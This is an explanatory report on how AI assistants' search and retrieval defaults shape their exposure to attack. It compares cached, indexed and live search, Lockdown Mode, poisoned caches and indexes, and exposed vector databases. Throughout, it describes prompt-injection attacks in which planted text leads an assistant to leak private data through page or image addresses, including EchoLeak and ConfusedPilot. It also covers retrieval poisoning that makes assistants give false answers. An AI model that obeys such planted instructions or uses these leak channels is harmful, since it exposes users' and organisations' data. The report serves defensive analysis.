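Journals tend to publish striking results, so an average of published studies can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that uses gaps in the pattern of results to estimate what missing studies would have found. It added eight studies with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. The researchers advise caution because such checks are less reliable when studies differ as much as these do.

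Newer methods gave a less favourable result for nudges, the broader group of techniques that steer choices without forbidding any. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and found an average effect size of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and found an average of 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The average for this category was 0.23 when only the most precise result from each study was used. Maier and colleagues consider the evidence for this category inconclusive.

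Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises that correction for assuming that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. They may have, but a lopsided curve with many small positive effects and a few large ones would also fit the data.

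The method that Replication Index prefers doesn't make this assumption, and it gives an average of 0.37 for the positive results. But this average leaves out the negative results, so it doesn't estimate the effect to expect from a new nudge. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to both the original and corrected averages because they combine studies that have too little in common.

*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults alone at 0.58, with a range of 0.17 to 1.00, based on just 14 effects. Nudges in general may also have smaller effects outside universities. The blog Regression to the Meat cites a comparison in which nudges changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in academic studies but only 1.4 when government teams used them. However, the main analysis of the government trials excluded changes of default and mostly covered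 measures such as reminders and simpler letters.

Defaults clearly change behaviour in many contexts, but their effect varies too much for anyone to apply the 27-point average to web search in an assistant. None of these reviews estimates the effect separately for administrators, who choose on behalf of other people.

### Administrators and Microsoft's security defaults

The best evidence on administrators comes from Microsoft's security defaults, a set of protections for signing in to work accounts. The most important is multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. When organisations had to turn MFA on themselves, few did. Microsoft's *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that, by the most optimistic measure, only about 9% of organisational users ever saw MFA.

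In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on the protections for new tenants. By January 2020 it had turned them on for more than 60,000, and another 5,000 tenants had opted in. A few hundred, roughly 1% or less, had opted out. Most of those wanted to use Conditional Access, a more advanced product that lets administrators write their own sign-in rules.

*Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that more than 30 million organisations had security defaults by May 2022 and that "most tenants simply leave it on", but gives no percentage. It also doesn't show how many administrators who left it on had examined the setting. Many may have done so and agreed with it, since the defaults require multi-factor authentication, which is standard security advice.

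Microsoft treated untouched settings as a sign that nobody was managing them. In 2022 it extended the protections to older tenants that hadn't changed any security setting since they were set up. Weinert explained that many organisations had no security experts, and often no IT team. Administrators received an email and then a prompt when they signed in. They could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out.

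Weinert also reported that organisations with security defaults experienced 80% less compromise than the overall tenant population. The two groups differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the setting itself reduced compromise by 80%. Microsoft first applied the defaults to new tenants, while older ones have had more time to build up forgotten accounts and reused passwords. Some organisations also had a reason to keep the defaults off because they depended on old email programs that can't use MFA. Attackers often get in through those programs, so these organisations would probably have had more break-ins anyway.

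The comparison group makes the figure even harder to interpret, because the overall population includes the protected tenants, along with large organisations that use Conditional Access and may attract more attackers. Weinert doesn't say whether the figure counts compromised accounts or compromised organisations. Estimating the defaults' causal effect would require comparing similar tenants that received them at different times, ideally in random order.

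MFA very probably prevents many break-ins. According to Weinert, more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked it. If about 9% of users had MFA and it made no difference, around 9% of hacked accounts would have had it too, rather than fewer than 0.1%. But the effect of making MFA the default also depends on how many organisations would have turned it on anyway.

### What vendors publish about AI search settings

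No vendor appears to have published how many administrators or users change the search settings of an AI assistant. Microsoft could probably count them for Copilot, since it identified the tenants that had never changed a security setting.

The nearest public figures are about how many people use a feature, rather than whether they change its settings. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), 12% of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month had never used search, compared with 1% of daily users. Someone in the 12% might work for an organisation that blocks search, or might only use ChatGPT to edit emails. The figures don't show whether the people who did search had chosen to or had found search already on.

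There is slight evidence that administrators change settings when they want something. One in four organisations paying for ChatGPT Enterprise hadn't turned on the connectors that link it to company data, according to SaaStr, a business-software site summarising OpenAI's report. This implies that three in four had, though SaaStr presents the figure as a failure. An organisation that wants answers from its own files will notice that they are missing and look for the setting, but it has no similar reason to open the policy page when web search already works.

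Organisations also differ in how much they use plugins, which can connect an assistant to company data and tools. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 21% of active users at the heaviest-using firms used plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms. The heaviest-using firms may also be more likely to review their search settings, but OpenAI doesn't report on that.

### A worked example with two switches

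A simple calculation with invented rates shows how the organisation's default and the user's default combine. Suppose 10% of administrators reverse whatever setting they receive and 5% of users reverse theirs.

A user has web search only if the administrator allows it and the user's own switch is on. If both start on, 90% of administrators leave search on, and 95% of their users do too:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5% of users

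If the organisation's setting starts off but the user's switch starts on, as in Copilot for US government customers, only the 10% of administrators who reverse the setting make search available:

0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 9.5% of users

| Organisation's default | User's default | Calculation | Users with web search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.90 × 0.95 | 85.5% |
| Off | On | 0.10 × 0.95 | 9.5% |
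| On | Off | 0.90 × 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Off | Off | 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.5% |

The user's default setting matters as much as the organisation's. At these rates, Microsoft's 2024 decision to turn the user's switch on by default would have raised the share of users with web search from 4.5% to 85.5%, even if no administrator changed a setting.

The example assumes organisations that reverse the setting are no larger than the others. If big hospitals with compliance departments were the ones turning search off, fewer than 85.5% of users would have it on. The example also assumes that users' decisions don't depend on what their administrator did. The 85.5% includes everyone with search switched on, some of whom may rarely ask a question that triggers a search.

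The least realistic assumption is that administrators are equally likely to reverse either default. People usually change a setting because they want a particular result. Suppose instead that 80% of administrators never look at the policy and the other 20% set it as they prefer. If those 20% are evenly split, the results are still 85.5% and 9.5%. If four in five of them want search on, perhaps because they follow Microsoft's advice, the results rise to 91.2% and 15.2%.

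The gap between the two defaults is 76 percentage points in both cases. It comes entirely from administrators who never check the setting, because the others end up with the setting they want whatever the default. Persuading those others that search is good or bad would therefore not narrow the gap, but getting more administrators to check would. If half of all administrators checked, the gap would fall to 47.5 points.

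## Stored copies of the web compared with live pages

Whether an assistant reads live pages or stored copies affects what an attacker can do and how current the answers are. OpenAI offers both kinds of search, and the default differs between its products.

### What happens in each kind of search

AWS's own search tool for OpenAI's models finds pages with Search and opens them with Fetch. Search returns titles, web addresses and short extracts from an index that Amazon maintains, while Fetch gets the text of a single page. The tool's setting for external access affects only Fetch, because Search always uses the index. Fetch reads only Amazon's stored copies when external access is off, but when it is on, Fetch contacts the live site if it can't find a stored copy first.

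When an assistant contacts a live site, the site's owner can see which address it requested. Suppose the hospital pharmacist has mentioned a patient while asking about tolvarine, and the assistant opens a page containing a hidden instruction. The instruction could tell the assistant to open another page on the attacker's site, at an address ending in the patient's name and diagnosis. The attacker can read those details in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. AWS warns that an agent could leak data this way and advises developers to turn off external access for sensitive work.

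Checking the cache first doesn't prevent this. Fetch won't find a stored copy for an address that the assistant has just made up, so it will contact the attacker's site.

A live site can also change a page for one visitor. It could send the assistant a page with an 80 mg limit for tolvarine, then show the correct 30 mg when the pharmacist clicks the citation. With cached search, the site receives no request when the pharmacist asks the question, so it can't change the page in response. But it could have sent a false version to the vendor's crawler, the program that collects pages, and everyone who searched the cache would get that version.

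Hostile text can reach a model through stored copies of web pages as well as live ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, can search the web, edit files and run commands. OpenAI's *Config basics* says that cached search, which uses stored copies, makes Codex less exposed to instructions planted in live pages, but it still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted.

In June 2026, Codex gained a mode between cached and live search. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes it using OpenAI's changelog and the code change that introduced it. In indexed mode, Codex sends queries to the live web but can open only the pages that OpenAI's servers approve, and users can't add pages to the approved list. This should block a made-up address containing a patient's name, since OpenAI would have had no reason to approve it.

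A smaller leak would still be possible in theory. If OpenAI had approved several of an attacker's pages and Codex loaded them live, the order of the visits could encode a secret. Each visit to one of n pages carries log₂ n bits, so an attacker with 32 approved pages would get 5 bits per visit and need 26 visits to steal a 128-bit encryption key. With a made-up address, which could contain the whole key, the attacker would need only one visit.

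| Attack step | Cached search | Indexed search | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the model | Yes, if the stored copy contains it | Yes, in a search extract or an approved page | Yes |
| The site alters a page for one visitor | Not when the question arrives, though the site may have misled the crawler | Possible if Codex loads an approved page live | Yes |
| Data leaves in the address of a page | No, if the tool contacts no outside site | Very hard, because OpenAI must have approved the address | Yes |

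The table covers only the search tool. Codex can also run commands, and a separate setting controls whether those commands can use the network. If a developer keeps cached search but gives commands open network access, data can still get out through the commands.

Vaughan rates the injection risk of cached search as minimal and writes that the content "has been crawled and sanitised" before it reaches Codex. OpenAI's documentation supports the claim that the content has been crawled, but doesn't guarantee that it has been sanitised. Vaughan also acknowledges that the short extracts in indexed mode can contain malicious instructions.

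Besides changing an answer, planted instructions can help an attacker run code on a user's computer. Vaughan cites a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate, which described how a crafted web page could do this through Codex on Windows. The attack combined prompt injection with a trick that made Codex run the wrong program.

### Which kind of search each OpenAI product uses

OpenAI's Agents API and Responses API let developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. Neither searches the web until the developer adds the search tool. Both then use live search by default, which is a less cautious setting than Codex's default.

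| Product | If nobody chooses | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's computer | Cached search | Live search if the developer gives Codex full access to the computer |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | No internet access while the agent works | Setup scripts have full internet access beforehand |
| Agents API, once the developer adds search | Live search | None listed |
| Responses API, once the developer adds search | Live search | An older preview tool can't be restricted to the cache |
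| ChatGPT in some regulated workspaces | Cached search | The contract and the workspace's configuration can change this |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex, when run on a developer's own computer, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and keeps its commands off the network. It also asks permission before certain actions. The full-access option, which OpenAI calls "yolo" for short, removes both protections and changes the search default from cached to live.

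OpenAI's default makes Codex start reading live pages when it can run any command without asking, which is also when a hostile page is most dangerous. Developers who remove the sandbox have presumably accepted some risk, but they may have been thinking about commands and not about search. They can avoid the change by setting the search mode explicitly. Those who only want to stop the permission prompts can turn them off separately and keep the sandbox.

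OpenAI turned internet access off by default for cloud tasks because it considered the access too risky. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. The bug report contains hidden instructions to run a command that sends the developer's latest commit message (a note describing a code change) to an outside server. The command couldn't send anything if internet access were off.

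Turning off internet access doesn't keep all outside text away from the agent. Setup scripts can download software packages before the agent starts, and a package's README file could contain a hidden instruction. OpenAI reduces the potential damage by removing passwords and other secrets from the environment after setup.

Developers who turn access on can limit it to certain sites and certain types of request. Allowing only requests that retrieve information would stop the command in OpenAI's example, which posts data to a server. But an agent could still put the data in the address of a page it retrieves, so the list of permitted sites matters too. OpenAI's ready-made list includes GitHub and the main package sites for Python and JavaScript, where almost anyone can publish. The list helps limit where data can go, but an agent using it can still read text written by strangers.

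### Who has to judge the risk

OpenAI has made the cautious choice for developers who use Codex, but its APIs leave the choice to whoever builds the application. The people who use the application may not know that a choice was made. For example, a hospital might buy a drug information assistant from a small software firm. If the firm's programmer added search without specifying a mode, the hospital's pharmacists would get live search.

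There are good reasons to treat the products differently. Codex often works alongside private code and can run commands, so a hostile page could do a lot of damage. An application that answers questions about football holds little worth stealing, and its users need recent results. Developers can also know what they will connect to the API, while OpenAI can't. But OpenAI lists the same live default for every agent built on the Agents API, including one that a developer connects to patient records, so leaving the decision to developers works only if they notice that they have a choice.

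In OpenAI's Responses API, setting "external_web_access" to false restricts search to stored content, but OpenAI says that the older preview version of the search tool ignores this setting and behaves as if it were set to true. A developer who added the setting to an old application that uses the preview version would therefore still have live search, and would have to read the documentation or test the application to find out.

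AWS copied OpenAI's live default so that developers wouldn't have to change their code, but it also requires a separate permission for contacting outside sites. Its standard full-access policy for the service doesn't include that permission. If a developer uses this policy and keeps the default search setting, every attempt to open a page fails, even when Amazon has a stored copy. The model can still answer from the short search extracts and cite the pages, and it may not mention that it never opened them. This is safer for the data than OpenAI's arrangement, but the answer may be worse. For example, the extract could include a dose limit but leave out an exception for kidney patients that appears further down the page.

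OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally. Administrators permit only cached search, and users can't override that setting. Administrators also prohibit full access, so nobody can get live search by removing the sandbox. Some of those computers presumably hold the company's most valuable code, so not every customer necessarily needs the same precautions. But OpenAI's security team, which knows the product well, preferred to choose between cached and live search centrally rather than leave the choice to staff.

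### What Lockdown Mode protects

ChatGPT users who are worried about data theft can turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits web browsing to stored pages. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. An administrator can require it for some or all members of a workspace.

Stealing data through prompt injection takes several steps. Hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, and the model then needs a way to send private information to the attacker. The chance of a theft is therefore

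P(theft) = r × f × o

where r is the chance that hostile text reaches the model, f is the chance that the model follows it, and o is the chance that the model then manages to send data out. Lockdown Mode works mainly on o. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the company's own network. This doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so a cleverly worded instruction can't talk its way past it.

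Hostile text can change an answer without any data leaving, so the chance of this is just r × f. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that planted instructions can still appear in cached pages and uploaded files and make an answer wrong. In the tolvarine example, Lockdown Mode would make it much harder for an attacker to learn the patient's name, but text in a stored page could still cause the assistant to leave out the kidney warning.

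Besides browsing, Lockdown Mode restricts other features that can send data out. It turns off deep research, in which ChatGPT reads many sources to write a report, and agent mode, in which it carries out tasks on websites. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web. Requesting an image can leak data in the same way as requesting a page, because the address may contain private information.

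Connected apps remain a risk in managed workspaces because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything if an attacker might see the result. For example, an assistant could leak a patient's name by adding it to a shared document that an outside supplier can open. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT still has to check the Codex settings.

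When OpenAI launched the mode, it said that most people didn't need it, and gave executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of those who might. Its help page now says the mode is for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. A hospital pharmacist fits the second description much better than the first.

The launch announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features that use the network. OpenAI says the industry hasn't fully addressed the risks of these features, but thinks users should be able to decide whether to accept them. One label appears on the screen where developers turn on internet access for Codex. That screen is a sensible place for a warning when the feature is off by default, because people have to visit it to turn the feature on. A similar label would be less useful for a feature that is on by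 default, since people who never change the setting might never see it.

### What stored copies miss and what they preserve

OpenAI says that pages are more likely to be missing from its cache or out of date if they are new, rarely visited or hard to find within a site. Other common causes are blocked crawlers, login requirements and content loaded by scripts. A regulator's new notice about an uncommon drug could easily have several of these problems.

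If a page isn't in the cache, ChatGPT may prompt the user to upload or paste it. The pharmacist can then provide the regulator's latest notice, but only if they know it exists. It is harder to know that a newer notice exists when the cache contains an older page that appears to answer the question, because there is then no obvious trigger for ChatGPT to request an upload.

Stored copies also change how long false information lasts. Suppose a vendor copies a page every T days, and someone adds a false dose that stays on the live page for d days before an editor removes it. If d is shorter than T and the timing is random, the chance that the vendor copies the false version is d/T. The false version then stays in the cache for T days, so the average time it spends there is

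(d/T) × T = d

Caching makes a brief error on a web page less likely to reach users but longer-lasting when it does, so the average time the error is available is the same as on the live page. If the vendor copies the page every 30 days and a false dose is up for six hours, the cache has only a 1 in 120 chance of picking it up. If it does, users of cached search can get the false dose for a month after the editor has removed it.

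The calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict when the vendor will copy the page. If the attacker could, they would add the false dose just before the copy, and users could be exposed to it for 30 days even if the live page was corrected within minutes. OpenAI doesn't promise a fixed schedule, which makes prediction harder. Timing hardly matters if the attacker owns the site, because the false page can stay up until the crawler comes.

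In the 2023 paper *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could put false text into AI training data by editing a Wikipedia article shortly before the site produced one of its regular snapshots. The snapshot would keep the false text even if an editor removed it from the live article minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues also studied image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user had to download the images. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two large collections. These experiments concerned training data and don't measure how often the same methods would work against a search cache. But the expired domains suggest a possible weakness in indexed search. If OpenAI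 approves an address and Codex later loads the page live, the owner may have changed the page in between.

An attacker may be able to manipulate AI answers without precise timing or an expired domain. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will find and repeat them, much as companies write pages to rank well on Google. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers influenced AI answers by manipulating public web content. A manipulated page can stay online for months, which gives both live search and a vendor's crawler plenty of time to find it.

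Stored copies can also preserve true information that someone wanted to remove. In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories that their owners had made private or deleted. The repositories belonged to more than 16,000 organisations, and Bing had stored their pages while they were public. Microsoft had stopped showing links to Bing's stored pages in ordinary search results, but Copilot could still use the copies. An organisation that had accidentally published a password in its code therefore had to change the password as well as make the repository private.

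## Who can add text to an organisation's own index

An organisation can turn off web search so that its assistant answers only from internal files, but outsiders may have written some of those files. A hospital's index might hold the formulary approved by its pharmacy committee, along with suppliers' leaflets, patients' emails and a former contractor's notes. The retriever scores all of them by how closely they resemble the question, so a supplier's leaflet can rank above the formulary.

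An outsider can plant text more easily if they can write to a place the assistant searches, and if software indexes new text there without anyone approving it.

| Route | Can an outsider write to it? | Is indexing automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Only with a guest account, an editing link or a stolen staff account | Usually, once the organisation has connected the drive |
| Wiki | Usually not, unless contractors or partners have accounts | Usually, once the organisation has connected the wiki |
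| Support tickets | Yes, customers write them | Only if the organisation feeds tickets into the index |
| Incoming email | Yes, anyone who knows an address | Yes in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for the recipient's own mailbox |
| Supplier files | Yes, the supplier writes them | Depends on whether software imports them or an employee saves them |
| Connected applications | Depends on the application; outsiders can often send calendar invitations, for example | Usually, once someone has connected the application |

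Email is the easiest way to add text to the index, but a message normally affects only its recipients, because Copilot retrieves only what its user has permission to open. A false page on the hospital's wiki would be harder to plant but could reach everyone who asks about tolvarine.

Companies sometimes index old support conversations so that an assistant can reuse the answers. The security company UpGuard (2025) found a database of customer support chats that appeared to belong to an online marketing service. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, found another database built from a company's support tickets. Customers write part of these conversations, so an attacker might only need to open a ticket and wait for the company to index it to get text into the index.

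The security of shared drives and supplier files depends more on how carefully the organisation manages them. In *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a developer's Chinese-language post on data poisoning, Eric (2026) lists common weaknesses but doesn't estimate how common they are. Outside collaborators may have permission to edit official policies, and nobody may check a supplier's new files for tampering. Some organisations review documents only for their file format. This review would accept a correctly formatted leaflet with a tolvarine limit of 80 mg.

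### An email and a shared document

The best-known example of the email route is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a software flaw that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The researchers showed that an outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts didn't catch them.

When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the organisation's own documents and follow the email's instructions. It would put internal information into the address of an image. The employee's browser would send that address out when it tried to load the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

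Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The fix blocked this particular attack, but Copilot still searches email because finding and summarising messages is one of its main uses.

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested an attack through shared documents. The attacker needed no special access, only the ability to save a file where Copilot would find it, as a junior employee or a contractor might. The file contained false business information and instructions for Copilot to prefer it to other documents. Copilot could repeat the false information to other employees even though a correct document was also available.

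The attack works because anyone who can save a file in a shared folder can also influence other people's answers. Fixing one bug wouldn't change that, because the product is designed to retrieve shared files. The researchers demonstrated the attack in their own tests and didn't report anyone using it against a real organisation.

### Databases open to the internet

An attacker who can write to the index can add text directly, without sending an email or sharing a file. Many in-house assistants keep their index in a vector database, which stores the vectors used in embedding search. Orca Security points out that these databases usually store the original text too, so anyone who can open one can read the documents.

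Chroma is a popular open-source vector database. By default it "does not require authentication", according to its documentation, as quoted by UpGuard. According to Chroma's migration notes, version 1.0.0, released in March 2025, "no longer provides built-in authentication implementations", so an operator who wants a login has to add one.

UpGuard notes that Elasticsearch, an older search database, also used to leave authentication to the application around it. Elasticsearch changed this default after many data leaks.

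In April 2025, UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet, of which 406 (35%) returned data to an anonymous visitor. The others either returned an authentication error or contained no data. UpGuard counted those two groups together, so the share that allowed anonymous access could be higher than 35% if some of the empty databases were also open. A month later, Trend Micro (2025) observed over 200 completely unprotected Chroma servers. The counts may differ because the two companies used different search methods or definitions.

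Most of the 406 open databases looked like experiments and held little unique data, so fewer working assistants were at risk than there were open databases. Some did appear to supply real chatbots, including several with details of hotels and flats to rent in and around India. About 60% of the databases had more than one collection of documents, 32% had five or more, and one had 4,315.

Other researchers found more sensitive material. Orca Security reports finding medical records, national ID numbers and passwords in open databases running Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma, but doesn't say how many databases it found. Customers had put passwords in support tickets, and Orca's researchers used some of them to log in to those customers' accounts on other services. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open Qdrant database containing more than a hundred pages of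 internal documents about uranium mining.

LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, argues that blaming users for keeping insecure defaults is too easy, because shipping software that is open by default is "a design choice". Orca Security also blames the defaults, along with developers who know more about machine learning than security.

A database without a login is exposed only if someone also lets the internet reach it. The default does little harm while a developer is testing Chroma on a laptop, but it becomes dangerous when the test turns into a product on a public server and nobody checks the setting again. The two-thirds of Chroma databases that returned no data to UpGuard must include some whose operators had added a login, but UpGuard's figures don't show how many.

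### Evidence that outsiders can write

These scans show that outsiders could read the databases, but poisoning a database requires write access. Researchers have good reason not to test for write access on other people's systems, because the test would change the data. UpGuard demonstrated poisoning on its own database by adding misleading documents, deleting correct ones and replacing others with text that directed users to an attacker's site.

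The same would probably work on many of the 406 databases, because a Chroma server without a login doesn't separate read access from write access. Some operators may have put a read-only filter in front of the server, so UpGuard's count of readable databases may include some that outsiders can't write to.

A scan is also unlikely to reveal whether someone has already poisoned a database. UpGuard gives the example of a stored sentence stating that a business is open from 9 am to 10 pm. A scanner could read that sentence but couldn't determine whether the business really closes at 6 pm.

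Several flaws published in 2026 provide direct evidence of write access.

| Flaw | Who could write | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | Anyone who can reach the Python server | None reported by November 5, 2026 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45830 and CVE-2026-8828 | Any logged-in user who knows a collection's identifier | None in the latest release when HiddenLayer published in June 2026 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45831 | Any user with write permission in one tenant | None in the latest release when HiddenLayer published in June 2026 |
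| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Anyone who can reach its management port | Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 |
| AnythingLLM, CVE-2026-24477 | Anyone who can reach the application, if it uses Qdrant with a key | Version 1.10.0 |

The most serious Chroma flaw lets an attacker run code on its Python server without logging in. A request to create a collection can name the embedding model that the collection will use. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, showed that the server downloads that model, and can run code that comes with it, before checking whether the sender has logged in. The server then rejects the request, but the attacker's code has already run, giving the attacker control of the server process and access to all the data stored on disk.

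Tonglet works for the security company HiddenLayer, which first contacted Chroma about the flaw in February 2026. It tried several other channels, received no response, and published in May. In June, *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, gave 1.5.9 as the last affected version and listed no fix. The security company Hadrian also found the steps in the same unsafe order in 1.5.9. The vulnerability tracker run by the security vendor HOL still showed no fixed version on November 5.

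It isn't clear how many Chroma servers are vulnerable. Tonglet found that 73% of those visible on the internet were running version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. But the flaw affects only the Python server, and some of those machines were probably running the newer server, written in Rust. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* gives the same 73% as an estimate of the deployments affected, without excluding the Rust servers.

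Positive Technologies also describes the flaw as actively exploited, but HOL's tracker did not mark it as known to be exploited. Exploitation is plausible because the details are public and no fix is available, though the conflicting reports don't establish that it has happened.

Tonglet recommends the Rust server, which avoids this flaw. However, version 1.0.0, which introduced the Rust rewrite, also dropped built-in authentication, so an operator who follows the advice still has to set up a login or keep outsiders off the network.

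Chroma may not keep one customer's documents separate from another's, even when users have to log in. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes a flaw in the Rust version that lets any logged-in user read, change or delete a collection in any tenant. The user needs only the collection's identifier, because Chroma looks up the collection without checking which tenant owns it.

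HiddenLayer reported the same flaw in the Python version, back to 0.4.17. OSV's record, last modified on October 28, still described the flaw as affecting version 0.4.17 "or later". HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes a related mistake in how Chroma checks users' roles. Chroma checks that a user has permission to write, but doesn't check which tenant the permission covers.

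For example, a software firm might run drug information assistants for several hospitals on one Chroma server. With the first flaw, someone who had database access for one hospital and knew the right collection identifier could change another hospital's tolvarine limit. With the second, a user whose role allowed writing to one hospital's data could write to every hospital's data. These attacks require an account, and a collection's identifier is hard to guess, so they are harder than writing to a database with no login.

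Even with authentication turned on, Milvus accepted data commands without a login on a second network port intended for monitoring and management, according to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026). Milvus opened this port by default, and anyone who could reach it could add or delete data and create user accounts.

The advisory reports that a significant number of Milvus servers with this port open were visible on the internet. Attackers could have reached these servers, but this isn't evidence that any did. The fix came out in February 2026, so servers that haven't been updated since then may still be vulnerable.

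The Milvus flaw shows that defaults can be dangerous even when someone examines them. An administrator could have noticed that authentication was off, turned it on and reasonably believed that the database was safe. To find the problem, they would have had to check which ports were open and test whether each one required a login.

Some operators of AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with documents, faced a similar risk. They had set a key to protect the application's Qdrant database, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24477* describes a flaw in AnythingLLM that could reveal the key to visitors who hadn't logged in. The key gave full read and write access to the database, which often holds the application's main collection of documents.

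### Following a revoked refund policy

Deleting a planted document may not remove it from the assistant's answers, because the index may still hold passages copied from it.

Eric tested this with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days. An outside editor then published a version that allowed them for 180 days, and the software indexed it although nobody had reviewed it. When Eric revoked the 180-day version, the 30-day version became official again, but the index didn't change. All five test queries still retrieved the 180-day policy. It disappeared from the results only after Eric rebuilt the index.

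The test used one policy and simple word matching, with no vector database. Eric deliberately allowed the unreviewed version into the index, and the retriever could return only what the index contained, so the design made the result almost certain. The test shows how a revoked document can survive, but it doesn't measure how long one survives in a commercial product.

A working system can have more copies than Eric's test did. Suppose a shop revokes the 180-day policy at 9 am on Monday. Its software rebuilds the index every night at 2 am, and the assistant saves each answer for 24 hours to reply faster to repeated questions.

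| Copy | What it contains after the shop revokes the policy | When the 180-day limit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Official policy | 30 days | Monday, 9 am |
| Passages and vectors in the index | 180 days, possibly in two overlapping passages | Tuesday, 2 am, if the rebuild works |
| Saved answers | 180 days | 24 hours after the assistant wrote each answer |
| Second copy of the index, kept in case the first fails | 180 days | When the shop's software updates that copy too |
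| Backup | 180 days | When the backup expires; restoring it before then brings the policy back |
| Support tickets that quote the assistant | 180 days | When someone finds and corrects them |

With OpenAI's default overlap between passages, most of a long document appears in two of them. An employee who deletes the bad text from the shop's index by hand may therefore remove one copy and leave the other in place.

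The delays can also add up. If the shop rebuilds the index every R hours and saves answers for C hours, the assistant can give the wrong refund period for up to

R + C

hours after the shop revokes the policy. In this example the maximum is 48 hours. If a customer asks about refunds at 1:59 am on Tuesday, just before the rebuild, the assistant answers from the old index and saves "180 days" until 1:59 am on Wednesday. That is almost 41 hours after the shop corrected the policy.

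The formula holds only if the rebuild works and reading a saved answer doesn't extend how long it is kept. If each new request restarted the 24 hours, the wrong answer to a popular question could stay available indefinitely. Eric notes that old text can also survive because a rebuild fails, jobs get stuck in a queue or a deletion finishes only partly. All of this can happen without an attacker, and the shop's policy page would show the correct version throughout.

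*ConfusedPilot* found a similar problem in Copilot, a commercial product. It could reveal information from a deleted document because the retrieval system had kept a cached copy. This affects confidentiality as well as accuracy, since an employee might delete a file because colleagues shouldn't have been able to read it.

Copies in support tickets may be the hardest to correct. Suppose an employee pastes the assistant's answer into a reply to a customer, and the shop later adds its tickets to the index. The 180-day limit then appears in a new document under the employee's name. Rebuilding the index from the original files won't remove it, because the ticket is now one of those files.

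## How planted documents change answers

A planted document changes an answer only if it is among the top k documents retrieved and the model bases its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(R) × P(A | R)

R means the planted document reaches the top k, and A means the model gives the attacker's answer. The formula assumes the model wouldn't give that answer without the document.

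Suppose an attacker plants a leaflet in the hospital's index that puts the tolvarine limit at 80 mg, and staff ask about the limit in 100 different ways. The retriever returns the leaflet for 90 of the questions, and the model answers 80 mg for 54 of those 90:

0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, or 54%

Getting the leaflet into the top k every time would raise the attack's success rate only to 60%. If the attacker instead reworded it so that the model repeated the false limit 95% of the time, the rate would rise to 85.5%.

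A planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to a false answer, and it can easily meet only one of these conditions. Zou and colleagues planted texts that contained only the question. The retriever returned all of them, but the attack succeeded for 3% of questions because the texts gave the model no false answer to repeat. Another method tuned its texts to steer the model without optimizing them for retrieval. None of those texts reached the top five results, and the attack succeeded for 2% of questions.

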